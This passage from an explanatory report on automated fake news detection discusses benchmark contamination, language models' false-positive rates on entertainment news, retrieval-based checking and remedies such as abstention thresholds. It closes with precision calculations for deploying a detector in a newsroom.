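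measured accuracy = c + (1 − c) × a

If a model is 60% accurate on new stories and has memorized the correct labels for a quarter of the test items, its measured accuracy is 70%. This would make a detector that is only slightly better than guessing look quite useful.

Xu and Yan (2025), in *TripleFact*, measured the effect by deliberately contaminating a model. Their tests used short claims instead of articles. In one test, a program collected posts from trending topics on X for a week, and GPT-4o mini turned them into claims. The tested model judged each claim using web pages from a search, and the researchers took the correct labels from fact-checkers several days later. The score combined accuracy with the share of answers that cited at least three web pages.

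GPT-4o mini scored 0.62 on this test. Xu and Yan then fine-tuned it on different kinds of leaked material. Training on articles with similar themes lowered the score to 0.57. Training on the test texts without their labels raised it to 0.68, and including the labels raised it to 0.85.

The jump from 0.62 to 0.85 is probably close to a worst case, because fine-tuning on the test items affects a model much more than a few pages among the trillions of words in its training data. But in fake news detection, texts and labels often leak into training data together, since a fact-checking article states a claim and gives the verdict on it.

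Xu and Yan also looked for signs that ordinary models had memorised LIAR2, an updated collection of PolitiFact claims. They replaced real names with invented ones, so that a claim about Pfizer became a claim about "VaxGen". A model that relied on memorised information about Pfizer should do worse on the altered claim. Of 17 models, ten did worse and seven did better. Llama 3 70B had the largest fall, at 9.8 percentage points.

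This is mild evidence against heavy memorisation. The test can detect memorisation, since the deliberately contaminated GPT-4o mini lost 18 points when the names changed. However, accuracy on the renamed claims was between 14% and 34%, so many models had little accuracy to lose. Changing names also leaves the rest of a claim's wording intact, and a model could have memorised that instead. Testing on news published after a model's training data ends is safer, although the model may still have learned about the publishers from earlier data.

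### Honest entertainment news called fake

An average score can also hide errors that fall mostly on one genre. Lai (2026) tested for this in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, using only articles labelled real from GossipCop, the celebrity-news part of FakeNewsNet. Lai used DeepSeek-V3.2 to sort the articles by genre and kept 1,421 entertainment articles and 379 hard-news articles. In a check of 400 articles, the genre labels matched the agreed judgement of two people 93% of the time. Lai then gave four models the text of each article and a neutral instruction to call it real or fake.

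| Model | Real entertainment news called fake | Real hard news called fake | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% | 7.4% | 10.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% | 8.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.2 |

The differences for DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 are far too large to be due to chance. The two models also made many of the same mistakes. They flagged 135 of the same entertainment articles, compared with about 52 expected at these error rates if their errors were unrelated.

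Claude and Gemini have much lower false-positive rates, but those rates don't measure how many false articles a model catches. Lai measured recall only for DeepSeek, which caught 51.3% of 347 false entertainment articles. If a quarter of entertainment articles were false, as in FakeNewsNet as a whole, DeepSeek would correctly flag about 128 articles in every 1,000 and wrongly flag about 131, so roughly half of its flags would be wrong.

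It is less clear that entertainment as a genre causes the gap. The instruction for sorting the articles described entertainment gossip as exaggerated and emotionally vivid, and hard news as factual and neutral, so the models could partly be responding to tone. GossipCop's hard news is also an unusual sample. It includes reports on new rules for the Oscars and on the toxicology results after the singer Prince's death, so the findings may not apply to political or economic news.

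### Rewriting the article or the instruction

To test whether style was responsible, Lai had DeepSeek rewrite 50 real entertainment articles in the style of hard news. All four models then judged both versions.

| Model | Originals called fake | Rewrites called fake |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 of 50 | 16 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 |

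If style caused most of the errors, the rewrites should have reduced them, but they did not. GPT-5.2 seemed to become more suspicious, correcting two errors and making seven new ones, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 18% of the time. The rewrites were 40% shorter than the originals and kept only about half of the named people, places and organisations. A reader might find a short, plain report with few names less trustworthy than the original, so the loss of detail could have cancelled out any benefit from the calmer style.

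Lai also tried four other instructions. One reminded the model that celebrity events are often verifiable, one told it to assess specific claims, and one combined the two. The fourth told the model to act as a fact-checker with expertise in entertainment journalism. In a small trial on each of the two suspicious models, the fact-checker instruction worked best for DeepSeek, but no instruction helped GPT-5.2 much. With the fact-checker instruction, GPT-5.2 corrected three of 33 errors and made seven new ones.

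Lai then ran the fact-checker instruction on all 249 entertainment articles that DeepSeek had wrongly flagged, and reran the neutral instruction in the same session for comparison. In the neutral rerun, DeepSeek called 94 of the 249 articles real (37.8%), although neither the articles nor the instruction had changed. Lai had set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, to zero, but this evidently did not make the service's answers repeatable.

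Of the 155 articles that DeepSeek flagged again, the fact-checker instruction corrected 77, or 49.7%. Recall on the false articles stayed about the same, at 53.9%, so the model had not simply become more lenient. But some of those 77 articles might have changed label without the instruction. Asking the neutral question a third time would have shown how many. Without that control, 49.7% probably overstates the benefit.

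Lai reran only the articles that DeepSeek had flagged, so the rerun could only lower the measured false-positive rate and doesn't show that the true rate is below 17.5%. Some of the 1,172 articles that passed the first time might have failed on a second attempt. The instability matters more for individual articles than for the average, because the same honest story could pass in one run and fail in the next.

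Lai also read the models' one-sentence explanations for 85 of the errors to look for reasons. In 29 cases, the explanation only treated a claim about someone's private life as impossible to verify. In 21, it only treated entertainment journalism as less trustworthy in general, and in six it did both. The other 29 fitted neither pattern. One person coded the explanations, the articles were not a random sample, and a model's explanation may not reflect what produced its answer.

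OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since these tests, so the exact rates are already out of date, but the variation between models is likely to last longer. One model wrongly flagged a fifth of real entertainment news, while another flagged 1% of the same articles in the same month, so a newsroom cannot assume that one language model's results apply to another.

### Looking for evidence outside the article

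A report of a celebrity's divorce is hard to judge by its wording but easy to check against a court record. Retrieval-based systems try to do this in a few steps:

1. A program picks out the claims, names and dates in an article that someone could check.
2. It sends them to a search engine or a collection of documents.
3. It selects the passages that seem most relevant.
4. A language model compares the passages with the article and gives a verdict, or reports that the evidence is insufficient.

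This lets the verdict depend on more than the text and the model's memory, which should help with recent events and with facts that the article omits.

Even for a large model, language alone is a poor basis for judging whether news is fake. *Too Good to Be True?* (Gambarra, Jerônimo and Campelo, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Large 2 could identify fake news from linguistic features only. Performance was consistently low, and detailed instructions with examples did not solve the problem. Newer models have replaced all four, but even a better model cannot find evidence in a text that doesn't contain it.

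*ZoFia* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that extracts the most important names from a story, searches two kinds of source for them, and has several language models debate the result. On two public datasets, it did better than existing zero-shot methods and most methods that use a few labelled examples. This suggests that retrieval helps, but public datasets of old news may overstate how much. A search for a famous hoax can return the fact-checking article that debunked it, which in effect gives the system the label, but no such article exists when a hoax first appears.

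The live test by Xu and Yan is closer to real use because the models answered before fact-checkers had reached a verdict. Each model received up to ten web pages found through Google. OpenAI's o1-preview was the most accurate, at 87.8%, and Llama 3.2 3B was the least accurate, at 35.9%. Weak models apparently could not make good use of the pages. All 17 models tested have since been superseded.

All 17 models also scored higher with web pages than on a set of 200 real and invented stories that they judged without any. With pages, o1-preview scored 0.878, compared with 0.718 on the stories. The two tests used different items and different measures, so the gap doesn't measure what retrieval added. Measuring that would require the same model to judge the same claims with and without the pages.

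Retrieval can go wrong at each step. If the program searches for the wrong name, it may find an accurate report of a different event. In the first hours of a story, the search may return only copies of the original report, and ten websites repeating one false claim can look like ten confirmations. Private matters such as a family quarrel may have no public record. If a headline is misleading, a search may well confirm its literal claim. For example, the search may find evidence that some tap water broke the legal limit for lead, but not that only three homes in 400 were affected.

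The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a large test of commercial AI assistants, which use language models to answer from sources. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers to questions about the news. The answers came from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025.

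The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common weakness. 31% of answers had a serious sourcing error, such as a missing source or one that did not support the text. The assistants did worst on stories that were still developing. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

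These assistants were answering questions, not labelling articles, so 45% is not an error rate for a detector. The result does show that assistants with access to sources can still give answers the sources don't support. The 3,113 questions included some where the evidence was still changing, but the assistants refused to answer only 17.

### When the evidence is a joke

The EBU study documents one clear case of satire repeated as fact. In June 2025, Radio France asked Gemini, in French, whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini cited a Radio France segment called "Charline Explodes the Facts" and quoted a crude joke from it as evidence, without mentioning that the segment is satire. Gemini also changed the wording of the joke, and its link led to a video from the British newspaper The Telegraph that contained none of the information.

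The question made the mistake more likely because the researchers had asked the assistants to use each broadcaster's own material where possible. This pushed Gemini towards whatever Radio France had published on the subject. But people do ask for answers from outlets they trust, and a reader who did so here would have had little reason to suspect a joke.

A list of satirical websites would not have caught this error, because Radio France is a serious broadcaster that also makes comedy. A rating for the outlet would have marked the segment as reliable. To avoid the mistake, a system needs a label for the individual programme or article, such as a publisher's "satire" or "humour" tag, and must keep that label when it extracts the text.

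The study doesn't measure how often this happens, because its journalists rated accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, added opinion, and context, but did not count satire separately. The assistants have also changed since. Even before this study, the share of their answers to the BBC's own questions with a significant problem fell from 51% in the first round of testing to 37% in the second. Google's Gemini was the weakest of the four assistants, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, so the satire case may reflect that version of Gemini more than AI assistants in general.

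## Which remedies reduce the failure?

Language models perform more consistently than trained detectors on unfamiliar news, but trained detectors are far cheaper to run, so developers still try to fix them. Most remedies change what the detector learns, while abstention leaves the detector unchanged and sends uncertain cases to a person.

### More varied training data

If all the reliable articles in a training set come from one outlet, a detector can identify them by that outlet's style. When they come from a hundred outlets instead, the detector has to rely on features that many of those outlets share.

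The misinfo-general researchers tested the effect of publisher diversity by removing publishers from the training data. For each Media Bias/Fact Check category, they kept only the one, two or three most prolific publishers, which still left hundreds of thousands of articles in each training set. They did not change the test set of unseen publishers. *Yesterday's News* reports that with one publisher per category, the generalisation gap in MCC grew from about 0.1 to an average of 0.5. The gap shrank as the researchers put publishers back.

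With the full training set, the detector's MCC on familiar publishers was 0.48. With the narrower set, its MCC was 0.5 lower on unseen publishers than on familiar ones, so its score on familiar publishers must have risen unless it did worse than guessing on unseen ones. A rise is plausible because a handful of outlets is easy to tell apart. A developer who checked only the score on familiar publishers would have preferred the narrower set.

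Adding outlets to a small collection helps too. Kishi and colleagues trained BERT on Kaggle, FakeNewsNet or ISOT, first alone and then together with articles from NELA-GT-2019, each given its publisher's label. In a third version, they added the same articles without labels and used virtual adversarial training, which finds the small change to an input that would most alter the detector's output and trains the detector to keep its output stable under that change. The table gives macro-F1 on collections the detector had not trained on.

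| Trained on | Tested on | Alone | With NELA, publisher labels | With NELA, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | FakeNewsNet | 0.437 | 0.572 | 0.443 |
| Kaggle | ISOT | 0.816 | 0.927 | 0.616 |
| FakeNewsNet | Kaggle | 0.462 | 0.665 | 0.540 |
| FakeNewsNet | ISOT | 0.482 | 0.940 | 0.461 |
| ISOT | Kaggle | 0.354 | 0.704 | 0.401 |
| ISOT | FakeNewsNet | 0.224 | 0.589 | 0.232 |

The publisher labels raised F1 by 27 points (out of 100) on average and lowered it by only 0.7 points on the detector's original collection. Without the labels, the same articles lowered the average by 1.4 points, so the gain did not come just from the extra text. Training on NELA alone beat training on the mixture in five of the six tests, so the small, more carefully labelled collections added almost nothing on unfamiliar news.

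Adding more articles from the same collections helps little. Dell'Oglio and colleagues doubled the items they took from each of six collections, from 200 to 400, and DeBERTa's F1 on a mixed test set rose from 0.64 to 0.66.

Training on a wider variety of outlets helps only if they cover the kind of news the classifier will face. No version in the table scored above 0.59 on FakeNewsNet, where calling everything reliable would score 0.43. FakeNewsNet leans towards celebrity stories and NELA towards politics, so hundreds of extra outlets supplied few celebrity stories. Methods designed for unfamiliar topics also do worse on entertainment. In *A Multi-Agent Framework with Automated Decision Rule Optimization for Cross-Domain Misinformation Detection* (2025), three earlier neural methods were 70% to 74% accurate on disasters but only 56% to 58% on entertainment. The paper's own system, a group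 of language-model agents with automatically revised decision rules, was 81% accurate on disasters and 66% on entertainment.

### Hiding the publisher

A developer who cannot find more outlets can penalise the detector for recognising which outlet an article came from. McHardy, Adel and Klinger tried this in *Adversarial Training for Satire Detection* (2019), using about 330,000 German articles from four regular news outlets and eleven satirical sources.

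Their network has shared layers that turn the first 500 words of an article into a list of numbers. Two small classifiers use that list. One decides whether the article is satire, and the other, the adversary, names the publisher. Write J_s for the satire classifier's loss, which is high when its answers are wrong or unsure, and J_p for the adversary's. Training then pursues three goals at once:

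- The satire classifier minimises J_s.
- The adversary minimises J_p.
- The shared layers minimise J_s − λJ_p.

Because of the minus sign, the shared layers' total loss falls when the adversary's loss rises, and λ sets by how much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that relying on a site's favourite abbreviation would lower the satire loss by 0.05 and the publisher loss by 0.40. With λ = 0.2, this changes the total by −0.05 + 0.2 × 0.40 = +0.03, so training discourages it. Relying on an absurd plot twist that lowers the two losses by 0.05 and 0.10 changes the total by −0.03, so training keeps it. With λ = 0.7, the twist changes the total by +0.02, so training discourages it too.

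The results followed this pattern. The table gives percentages on the test set.

| Model | Satire precision | Satire recall | Satire F1 | Publisher F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 99.0 | 50.1 | 66.5 | 49.3 |
| λ = 0.2 | 99.4 | 49.4 | 66.0 | 39.5 |
| λ = 0.7 | 85.0 | 42.5 | 56.6 | 0.0 |

With λ = 0.2, the adversary identified publishers barely better than a program that always named the largest newspaper, the Süddeutsche Zeitung, which would have a publisher F1 of 37.8. The satire detection score fell by half a point. One satirical article opened with "dpo", a parody of the German news agency dpa that only Der Postillon uses. The model without an adversary gave most of its weight to that word, while the model with λ = 0.2 ignored it and concentrated on "die Mordserie" (the series of murders).

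The fall at λ = 0.7 probably occurs because a detector cannot lose all information about the publisher and still recognise satire. Every outlet in the collection is either wholly satirical or wholly regular, so telling satire from regular news also narrows the 15 possible publishers to 11 or four.

It is unknown whether the method achieves its purpose. McHardy and colleagues split their articles at random, so all 15 publishers could appear in both the training and test data, and they did not test the model on a satirical site it had never seen. The adversary's failure to identify the publisher is also weak evidence that the shared layers no longer encode it, since they may still encode it in a form that this particular classifier cannot detect. A stronger check would be to freeze the trained shared layers and train a new publisher classifier on them. McHardy and colleagues did this for the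 model without an adversary, but they appear to have used the adversary itself to score the others.

### Rewriting the article

Another remedy is to remove the shortcut from the text. *Truth over Tricks* proposes using a language model to rewrite every article before training and before classification. It tests a paraphrase, a summary meant to keep only information relevant to whether the article is true, and a neutral version that replaces one known cue, such as strong sentiment.

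The researchers tested this remedy against the shortcuts described earlier, which a language model had written into the items. DeBERTa's average accuracy over the 16 collections was 80.2% without an injected shortcut. Its accuracy with one was as follows.

| Injected cue | No remedy | Paraphrase | Summary | Neutral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 19.2% | 22.7% | 45.4% | 44.0% |
| Tone | 6.7% | 52.5% | 48.6% | 50.6% |
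| Word choice | 6.4% | 56.9% | 33.6% | 41.5% |
| Author's age | 74.6% | 71.9% | 69.5% | 72.2% |
| Author's gender | 74.0% | 71.9% | 69.8% | 72.8% |

The paper reports improvements of up to 838%, but that figure starts from an accuracy of 6.8%, when guessing would give about 50%. Rewriting the text mostly turned a reliably wrong detector into one close to guessing. CATCH did best with paraphrased text, scoring 67.7% under the word-choice shortcut, about ten points below its normal score. Combining two rewrites helped further on the vaccine tweets, where DeBERTa rose from 44.8% with neutral sentiment alone to 69.2% with neutral sentiment followed by a summary.

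In the rows for age and gender, rewriting lowered accuracy by one to five points. The language model was poor at imitating an author's age or gender, so the shortcut was weak and there was little to remove. The researchers suspect that rewriting slightly altered whether some items were true.

They did not test rewriting on unfamiliar collections, so it is unclear whether it would help a detector trained on ISOT classify articles from other newspapers. Rewriting could also make satire and misleading headlines harder to detect. A neutral version of a satirical story keeps the invented event but removes the joke, and a summary of an article may leave out the details that contradict its misleading headline.

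### Several specialist models

One detector for all news has to average over very different kinds of text. A mixture of experts trains several detectors and adds a small network, the gate, that decides how much weight each one gets for a given article. MERMAID, which did well in the leave-one-dataset-out tests, works this way. Liguori, Pisani and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking domain barriers*, build it in four steps:

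1. They train one detector on each source collection. Each consists of a DeBERTa whose settings stay fixed and three trainable layers on top.
2. They train a copy of each detector further on 300 articles from each of the other collections.
3. They merge all the detectors adapted to one collection into a single expert, so that four collections yield four experts.
4. They freeze the experts and train the gate, which must also learn to name the collection that an article came from.

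The final probability is ŷ = z₁ŷ₁ + z₂ŷ₂ + …, where ŷ₁ is the first expert's probability that the article is false and z₁ is the weight the gate gives that expert. If four experts give 0.9, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and the gate weights them 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the final probability is 0.74.

Liguori and colleagues tested MERMAID on five collections, leaving each out of training in turn. It beat four competing methods on every collection, but its macro-F1 scores were still low, between 0.52 and 0.65. It is also sensitive to changes in its training formula. On the PolitiFact collection, removing any one of several terms cut macro-F1 from 0.58 to between 0.34 and 0.38, which is worse than guessing.

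Dell'Oglio and colleagues report that MERMAID was the best trained model on six of their ten left-out datasets. One of the six is a tie, and a copying error in their table makes the exact count uncertain. Zero-shot Qwen3 32B beat MERMAID on six of the ten datasets.

With little training data, the gate stopped spreading weight across its experts. In the mixed-training test, which used only 200 items from each collection, MERMAID's F1 on Cidii was 0.25, compared with 0.94 for an ordinary DeBERTa. Dell'Oglio and colleagues measured the imbalance by dividing the standard deviation of the experts' total weights by their mean. With ten experts, this ranges from 0, when all get equal weight, to 3, when one gets all of it. On FakeVsSatire it was 2.998.

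A high value on a single collection is not necessarily a fault, since all its articles might belong with the same expert. The mixed test set, with 40 items from every collection, gives better evidence. A gate that recognised collections would spread these items across experts and produce a low value, but the value was 2.42. If the items were mixed within each batch, one expert received roughly four fifths of the weight. Doubling the training items raised MERMAID's F1 from 0.52 to 0.82 on Cidii and from 0.47 to 0.68 on celebrity news, but lowered it from 0.64 to 0.54 on the mixed set.

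*Soft Merging of Experts with Adaptive Routing* (2023) found that, on images and general language tasks, several other ways of training a gate also tended to send most inputs to one expert. Liguori and colleagues saw this happen on CoAID, a health collection, where performance suffered, but relying on one expert worked well on two other collections.

### A label for satire, or the genre first

Unlike more data or better training, a third label for satire can resolve disagreement about what the labels mean, because the detector no longer has to classify a spoof as either true or false. An editor can then show the article with a tag instead of suppressing it.

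The third label, satire, needs enough examples to be useful, and these are scarce even in a collection as large as misinfo-general. Developers can give each satirical article more weight in training, but if the examples come from a few sites, the classifier will partly learn to recognize those sites rather than satire, as Stöckl's German experiment showed.

Adding labels also gives a classifier more similar classes to confuse. *Towards Unified Multimodal Misinformation Detection in Social Media* (2025) tests a system that sorts posts with text and pictures into five classes. Most errors were between related classes, and the system often mistook altered text for misinformation written by people.

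A developer can instead identify the genre first and then apply a detector trained for it. Errors in the first step carry over. Let r be the share of articles that the first step sorts correctly, a the accuracy of the right specialist, and b the accuracy of the wrong one:

overall accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × b

The system in the multimodal paper chose the right group of specialists about 91% of the time. If accuracy is 85% when the system chooses the right group and 50% when it chooses the wrong one, overall accuracy is 82%. With those two accuracies, the two-step system outperforms a single general detector with 75% accuracy only if it chooses the right group more than (0.75 − 0.50) / (0.85 − 0.50), or 71%, of the time. An unfamiliar source can lower all three rates together, making the system choose the right group less often and reducing accuracy after both right and wrong choices.

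Suppose a publisher labels satire first and exempts it from further checks. McHardy's model without an adversary detected only half the satirical articles, even from familiar sites. At that rate, 50 of every 100 satirical articles would go on to the detector for ordinary news. If that detector passed nine in ten, as the one trained on misinfo-general did, 45 of the original 100 would be labelled reliable.

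A satire filter can also make the opposite error and let false news through as satire. The MiniLM classifier of Chhetri and colleagues mistook 12% of fake post titles for satire. If a second detector caught 80% of the rest, the whole system would catch about 70% of fake titles (0.88 × 0.80).

Developers can make these errors less severe by weighting each specialist's output by the probability the first step assigns to its category. Suppose an article is 55% likely to be hard news and 45% likely to be entertainment, and the hard-news specialist gives a 0.8 probability that it is false while the entertainment specialist gives 0.2. The weighted result is 0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.53, whereas using the hard-news specialist alone would have given 0.8.

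### Letting the detector abstain

With an abstention threshold, a detector labels only the articles on which its confidence reaches the threshold and refers the rest to a person. If p is the detector's probability that an article is false, its confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p. A result of 0.53 is therefore a good reason to ask a person. Coverage is the share of articles the detector labels.

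The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes the result as trading coverage for accuracy. The table shows this trade for a hypothetical detector on 1,000 familiar and 1,000 unfamiliar articles.

| Minimum confidence | Familiar articles labelled | Wrong | Error rate | Unfamiliar articles labelled | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (no abstention) | 1,000 | 105 | 10.5% | 1,000 | 294 | 29.4% |
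| 0.65 | 920 | 70 | 7.6% | 880 | 237 | 26.9% |
| 0.80 | 800 | 40 | 5.0% | 700 | 165 | 23.6% |
| 0.95 | 500 | 10 | 2.0% | 450 | 90 | 20.0% |

On familiar news, a threshold of 0.80 halves the error rate and gives people 200 articles to read. Reading more articles soon brings less benefit. The first 80 articles contain 35 errors, while the 300 between 0.80 and 0.95 contain only 30. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, found the same diminishing returns in calculations and simulations.

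They also recommend two thresholds instead of one. A newsroom could, for example, pass articles with p below 0.2, flag those above 0.95 and review the rest, so that flagging an article requires more certainty than passing it.

An abstention rule reduces errors only to the extent that the classifier's confidence predicts whether its labels are correct. On the unfamiliar news in the table, one in five confident labels is still wrong at the strictest threshold.

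Developers can check a detector's confidence on labelled articles. A well-calibrated detector is right about 80% of the time when it gives 80% confidence. A common fix for poor calibration is temperature scaling, which divides the detector's score by a constant T before converting it into a probability. Developers choose T using held-out articles. With T = 2, a score of 4 gives 88% instead of 98%.

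Temperature scaling brings confidence scores closer to the classifier's actual accuracy but leaves the articles in the same order. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out that accuracy after abstention does not change when every confidence score is rescaled in an order-preserving way. If a newsroom has time to review the 200 least certain articles, it will review the same 200 with or without scaling. The temperature, T, is also fitted to one kind of news and may be wrong for another.

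### Confident on unfamiliar text

A classifier can give strange text a high confidence score because the score measures how far an article lies from the line that separates the two labels, not how close the article is to anything in the training set.

The earlier detector that looked only for "Reuters" gave a 98% probability that an honest newspaper article was false, so it would not abstain even with a confidence threshold of 0.95. Training on a shortcut can make this overconfidence worse. In *Truth over Tricks*, the trained detectors became more confident as injected shortcuts lowered their accuracy. The calibration of the two zero-shot language models stayed fairly stable, but neither was accurate to begin with.

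*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes a similar weakness in question answering, where Kamath and colleagues found that raw confidence was unreliable when questions came from a new kind of source. They trained a second model to predict the first one's errors, and it worked better when its training data included some examples from outside the original data. For news, that would mean labelled articles from at least a few unfamiliar outlets or genres.

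Out-of-distribution detection tries to recognise unfamiliar inputs directly. The simplest baseline, which *PRISM* (2026) describes, treats a low maximum class probability as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. For a two-label detector, that probability is the same as the confidence score, so the detector would still flag the honest article.

An ensemble of several copies of a detector, trained with different random seeds, can do better by abstaining when the copies disagree. The three detectors in the earlier example disagreed widely about the honest article, so together they would abstain. But if every copy has learned to rely on the word "Reuters", they will agree on the wrong answer.

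A classifier can label a text correctly even when the text is flagged as unfamiliar. The misinfo-general detector did as well on pandemic news as on the articles it had trained on, so a filter that reacted to new words would have sent thousands of correctly labelled articles to reviewers. *PRISM* points out that methods for flagging unfamiliar inputs don't settle whether to correct or reject the prediction. It proposes retrieving similar past examples and checking a possible correction against them.

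### Tests of abstention on text

*FakeSpotter* (2026) describes a misinformation tool that places each text in one of six risk bands. The middle two bands mean "uncertain". On 153 test texts, the tool was 79.1% accurate. The published statistics imply 12 errors among the 29 uncertain texts (41%) and 20 among the other 124 (16%). Passing the uncertain texts to a person would cut the tool's error rate from 21% to 16%, and the tool would still label 81% of the texts.

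The difference between the bands is unlikely to be due to chance, but the test is small. The tool also combines two separate scores, and disagreement between them was a weaker warning sign. Accuracy was about 71% when they disagreed and 81% when they agreed.

The gain was larger in a related task. *Sem-Detect* (2026) presents a classifier that sorts peer reviews into those written by a person, those written by a language model, and those written by a person and polished by a model. Its average confidence was 0.91 when it was right and 0.72 when it was wrong. With a confidence threshold of 0.80, it labelled 79% of the reviews and was 94.7% accurate on them.

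These results show that confidence can rank errors usefully, but not that a threshold chosen on one kind of text suits another. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) sets a confidence threshold of 0.965 for a hate-speech detector on clean English text, then keeps it fixed for every other test condition, including text that mixes languages. It compares this threshold with a rule that sends a text to review when different versions of it lead to different decisions. A news developer could test whether a threshold carries over by choosing it on political articles, keeping it fixed, and measuring coverage and errors separately on satire, celebrity news and cut-off articles.

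Conformal abstention can set an advance cap on the share of all articles that receive a wrong label. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes that this cap does not apply to the labelled articles alone. If at most 5% of all articles may get a wrong label and the detector labels only half of them, up to 10% of its labels can be wrong. The guarantee also assumes that new articles are exchangeable with those used to set the rule (roughly, that both come from the same mixture in no particular order), which is no longer true when a new genre appears.

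## What does this mean for deploying a detector?

Most articles in a live news feed are accurate, so even a detector with a low false-positive rate can produce more wrong flags than right ones. The example detector from the first section has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. In an illustrative feed of 100,000 articles, 2% of them false, it catches 1,600 of the 2,000 false articles but also flags 4,900 of the 98,000 legitimate ones, which gives it a precision of about 25%.

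Detectors rarely make mistakes at the same rate in every genre. Suppose that a fifth of the legitimate articles are entertainment news and that the detector wrongly flags 17.5% of those, as DeepSeek-V3.2 did in Lai's test. The 19,600 entertainment articles then produce 3,430 wrong flags, and the other 78,400 produce 3,920. The total number of wrong flags rises to 7,350, and precision falls to 18%. Legitimate entertainment stories make up 38% of everything the detector flags.

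If a share π of the articles is false, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate, then:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

For 90% of flags to be correct on this feed at the same recall, a developer would have to get the false-positive rate below 0.18%, which means flagging fewer than two honest articles in a thousand. At the 1% rate that Gemini 3 Flash had on entertainment news in Lai's test, 62% of flags would be correct.

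The share of false articles matters as much as the detector does:

| Share of articles that are false | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 240 | 4,985 | 5% |
| 2% | 1,600 | 4,900 | 25% |
| 10% | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64% |
| 40% | 32,000 | 3,000 | 91% |

Published estimates cover almost the whole range of this table. On Facebook in early 2021, 0.3% of views of vaccine links went to stories that fact-checkers had flagged. *SoK*, Xiao and Mayer's review of misinformation detection, cites an analysis by Bozarth and colleagues of news about the 2016 US election. They found anything from 2% to 40% misinformation in the same articles, depending on which reference site supplied the labels.

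These figures are years old, and none of them describes the feed of a particular newsroom or platform. An organisation can estimate its own share of false articles by having people check a random sample. If they find 20 in 1,000, the true share is probably between 1.3% and 3.1%, and the detector's precision would be between 17% and 34%.

### What a wrong flag costs

A precision of 25% could be disastrous or quite useful, depending on what happens to an article after the detector flags it.

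| Use of the flag | If the article is honest | If the detector misses a false article |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | The article disappears | It stays up |
| Downranking | Fewer people see it, and the publisher may not notice why | It spreads as usual |
| Warning label | Readers see an unfounded accusation | Readers see no warning |
| Queue for fact-checkers | Someone wastes a few minutes | Nobody checks it unless a reader complains |
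| Research statistics | The estimate of false news is too high | The estimate is too low |

Xiong, Jiang and colleagues note in *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026), a review of 215 papers, that missed falsehoods let harm grow, while false positives erode users' trust.

Let G be the good done by acting on a false article and H the harm done by acting on an honest one. If p is the probability that an article is false, acting is worthwhile when pG > (1 − p)H, that is, when p > H / (G + H). If removing an honest article does 19 times as much harm as removing a false one does good, the threshold is 0.95. If sending an honest article to a fact-checker does one ninth as much harm as sending a false one does good, the threshold is 0.10. Both thresholds assume that the detector's probabilities are accurate, which is often untrue for unfamiliar news.

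Automatic removal is hard to justify in the illustrative feed. The detector would take down about three honest articles for every false one, so removal would help overall only if stopping one false article mattered more than suppressing three honest ones. Downranking is easier to undo, but it would affect honest and false articles in the same ratio. A label leaves the article available and lets readers judge it for themselves, but it also shows the detector's mistakes publicly, next to the publisher's name.

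The same detector looks much more useful for deciding which articles fact-checkers should read first. About one in four flagged articles is false, compared with one in 50 articles picked at random. Checking all 6,500 flagged articles at ten minutes each would still take about 1,080 hours, which is full-time work for seven people if the 100,000 articles were a month's intake. An organisation with two fact-checkers could check the highest-scoring articles first and leave the rest, although in the entertainment scenario honest celebrity stories might fill much of the queue.

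Human review also makes stronger action more defensible. Suppose the reviewers judge 95% of the flagged articles correctly. They confirm 1,520 of the 1,600 false ones and wrongly confirm 245 of the 4,900 honest ones, so 86% of the confirmed flags are right. This assumes that reviewers make mistakes at the same rate on every kind of article, but a deadpan satirical story that the software misclassifies could also fool a hurried reviewer.

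Research statistics need a correction instead of a review. The detector flags 6.5% of the feed, more than three times the true share of false articles. A researcher who knows the detector's recall and false-positive rate can recover the true share:

π = (flagged share − f) / (r − f) = (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.02

In the entertainment scenario, the detector flags 8.95% of the articles. A researcher who still assumed a false-positive rate of 5% would estimate that 5.3% of the news was false. If an outlet began to publish more celebrity stories, the same mistake would make misinformation appear to rise when it had not.

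### What Meta leaves to people

Meta gives software a limited role in judging misinformation. Outside the United States, according to Meta's *How fact-checking works*, updated in April 2025, its software looks for posts that are likely to be false, using signals such as people's reactions, user reports and comments that express disbelief. Meta may show these posts lower in people's feeds until independent fact-checkers review them. The fact-checkers can also choose posts themselves, and they decide the rating.

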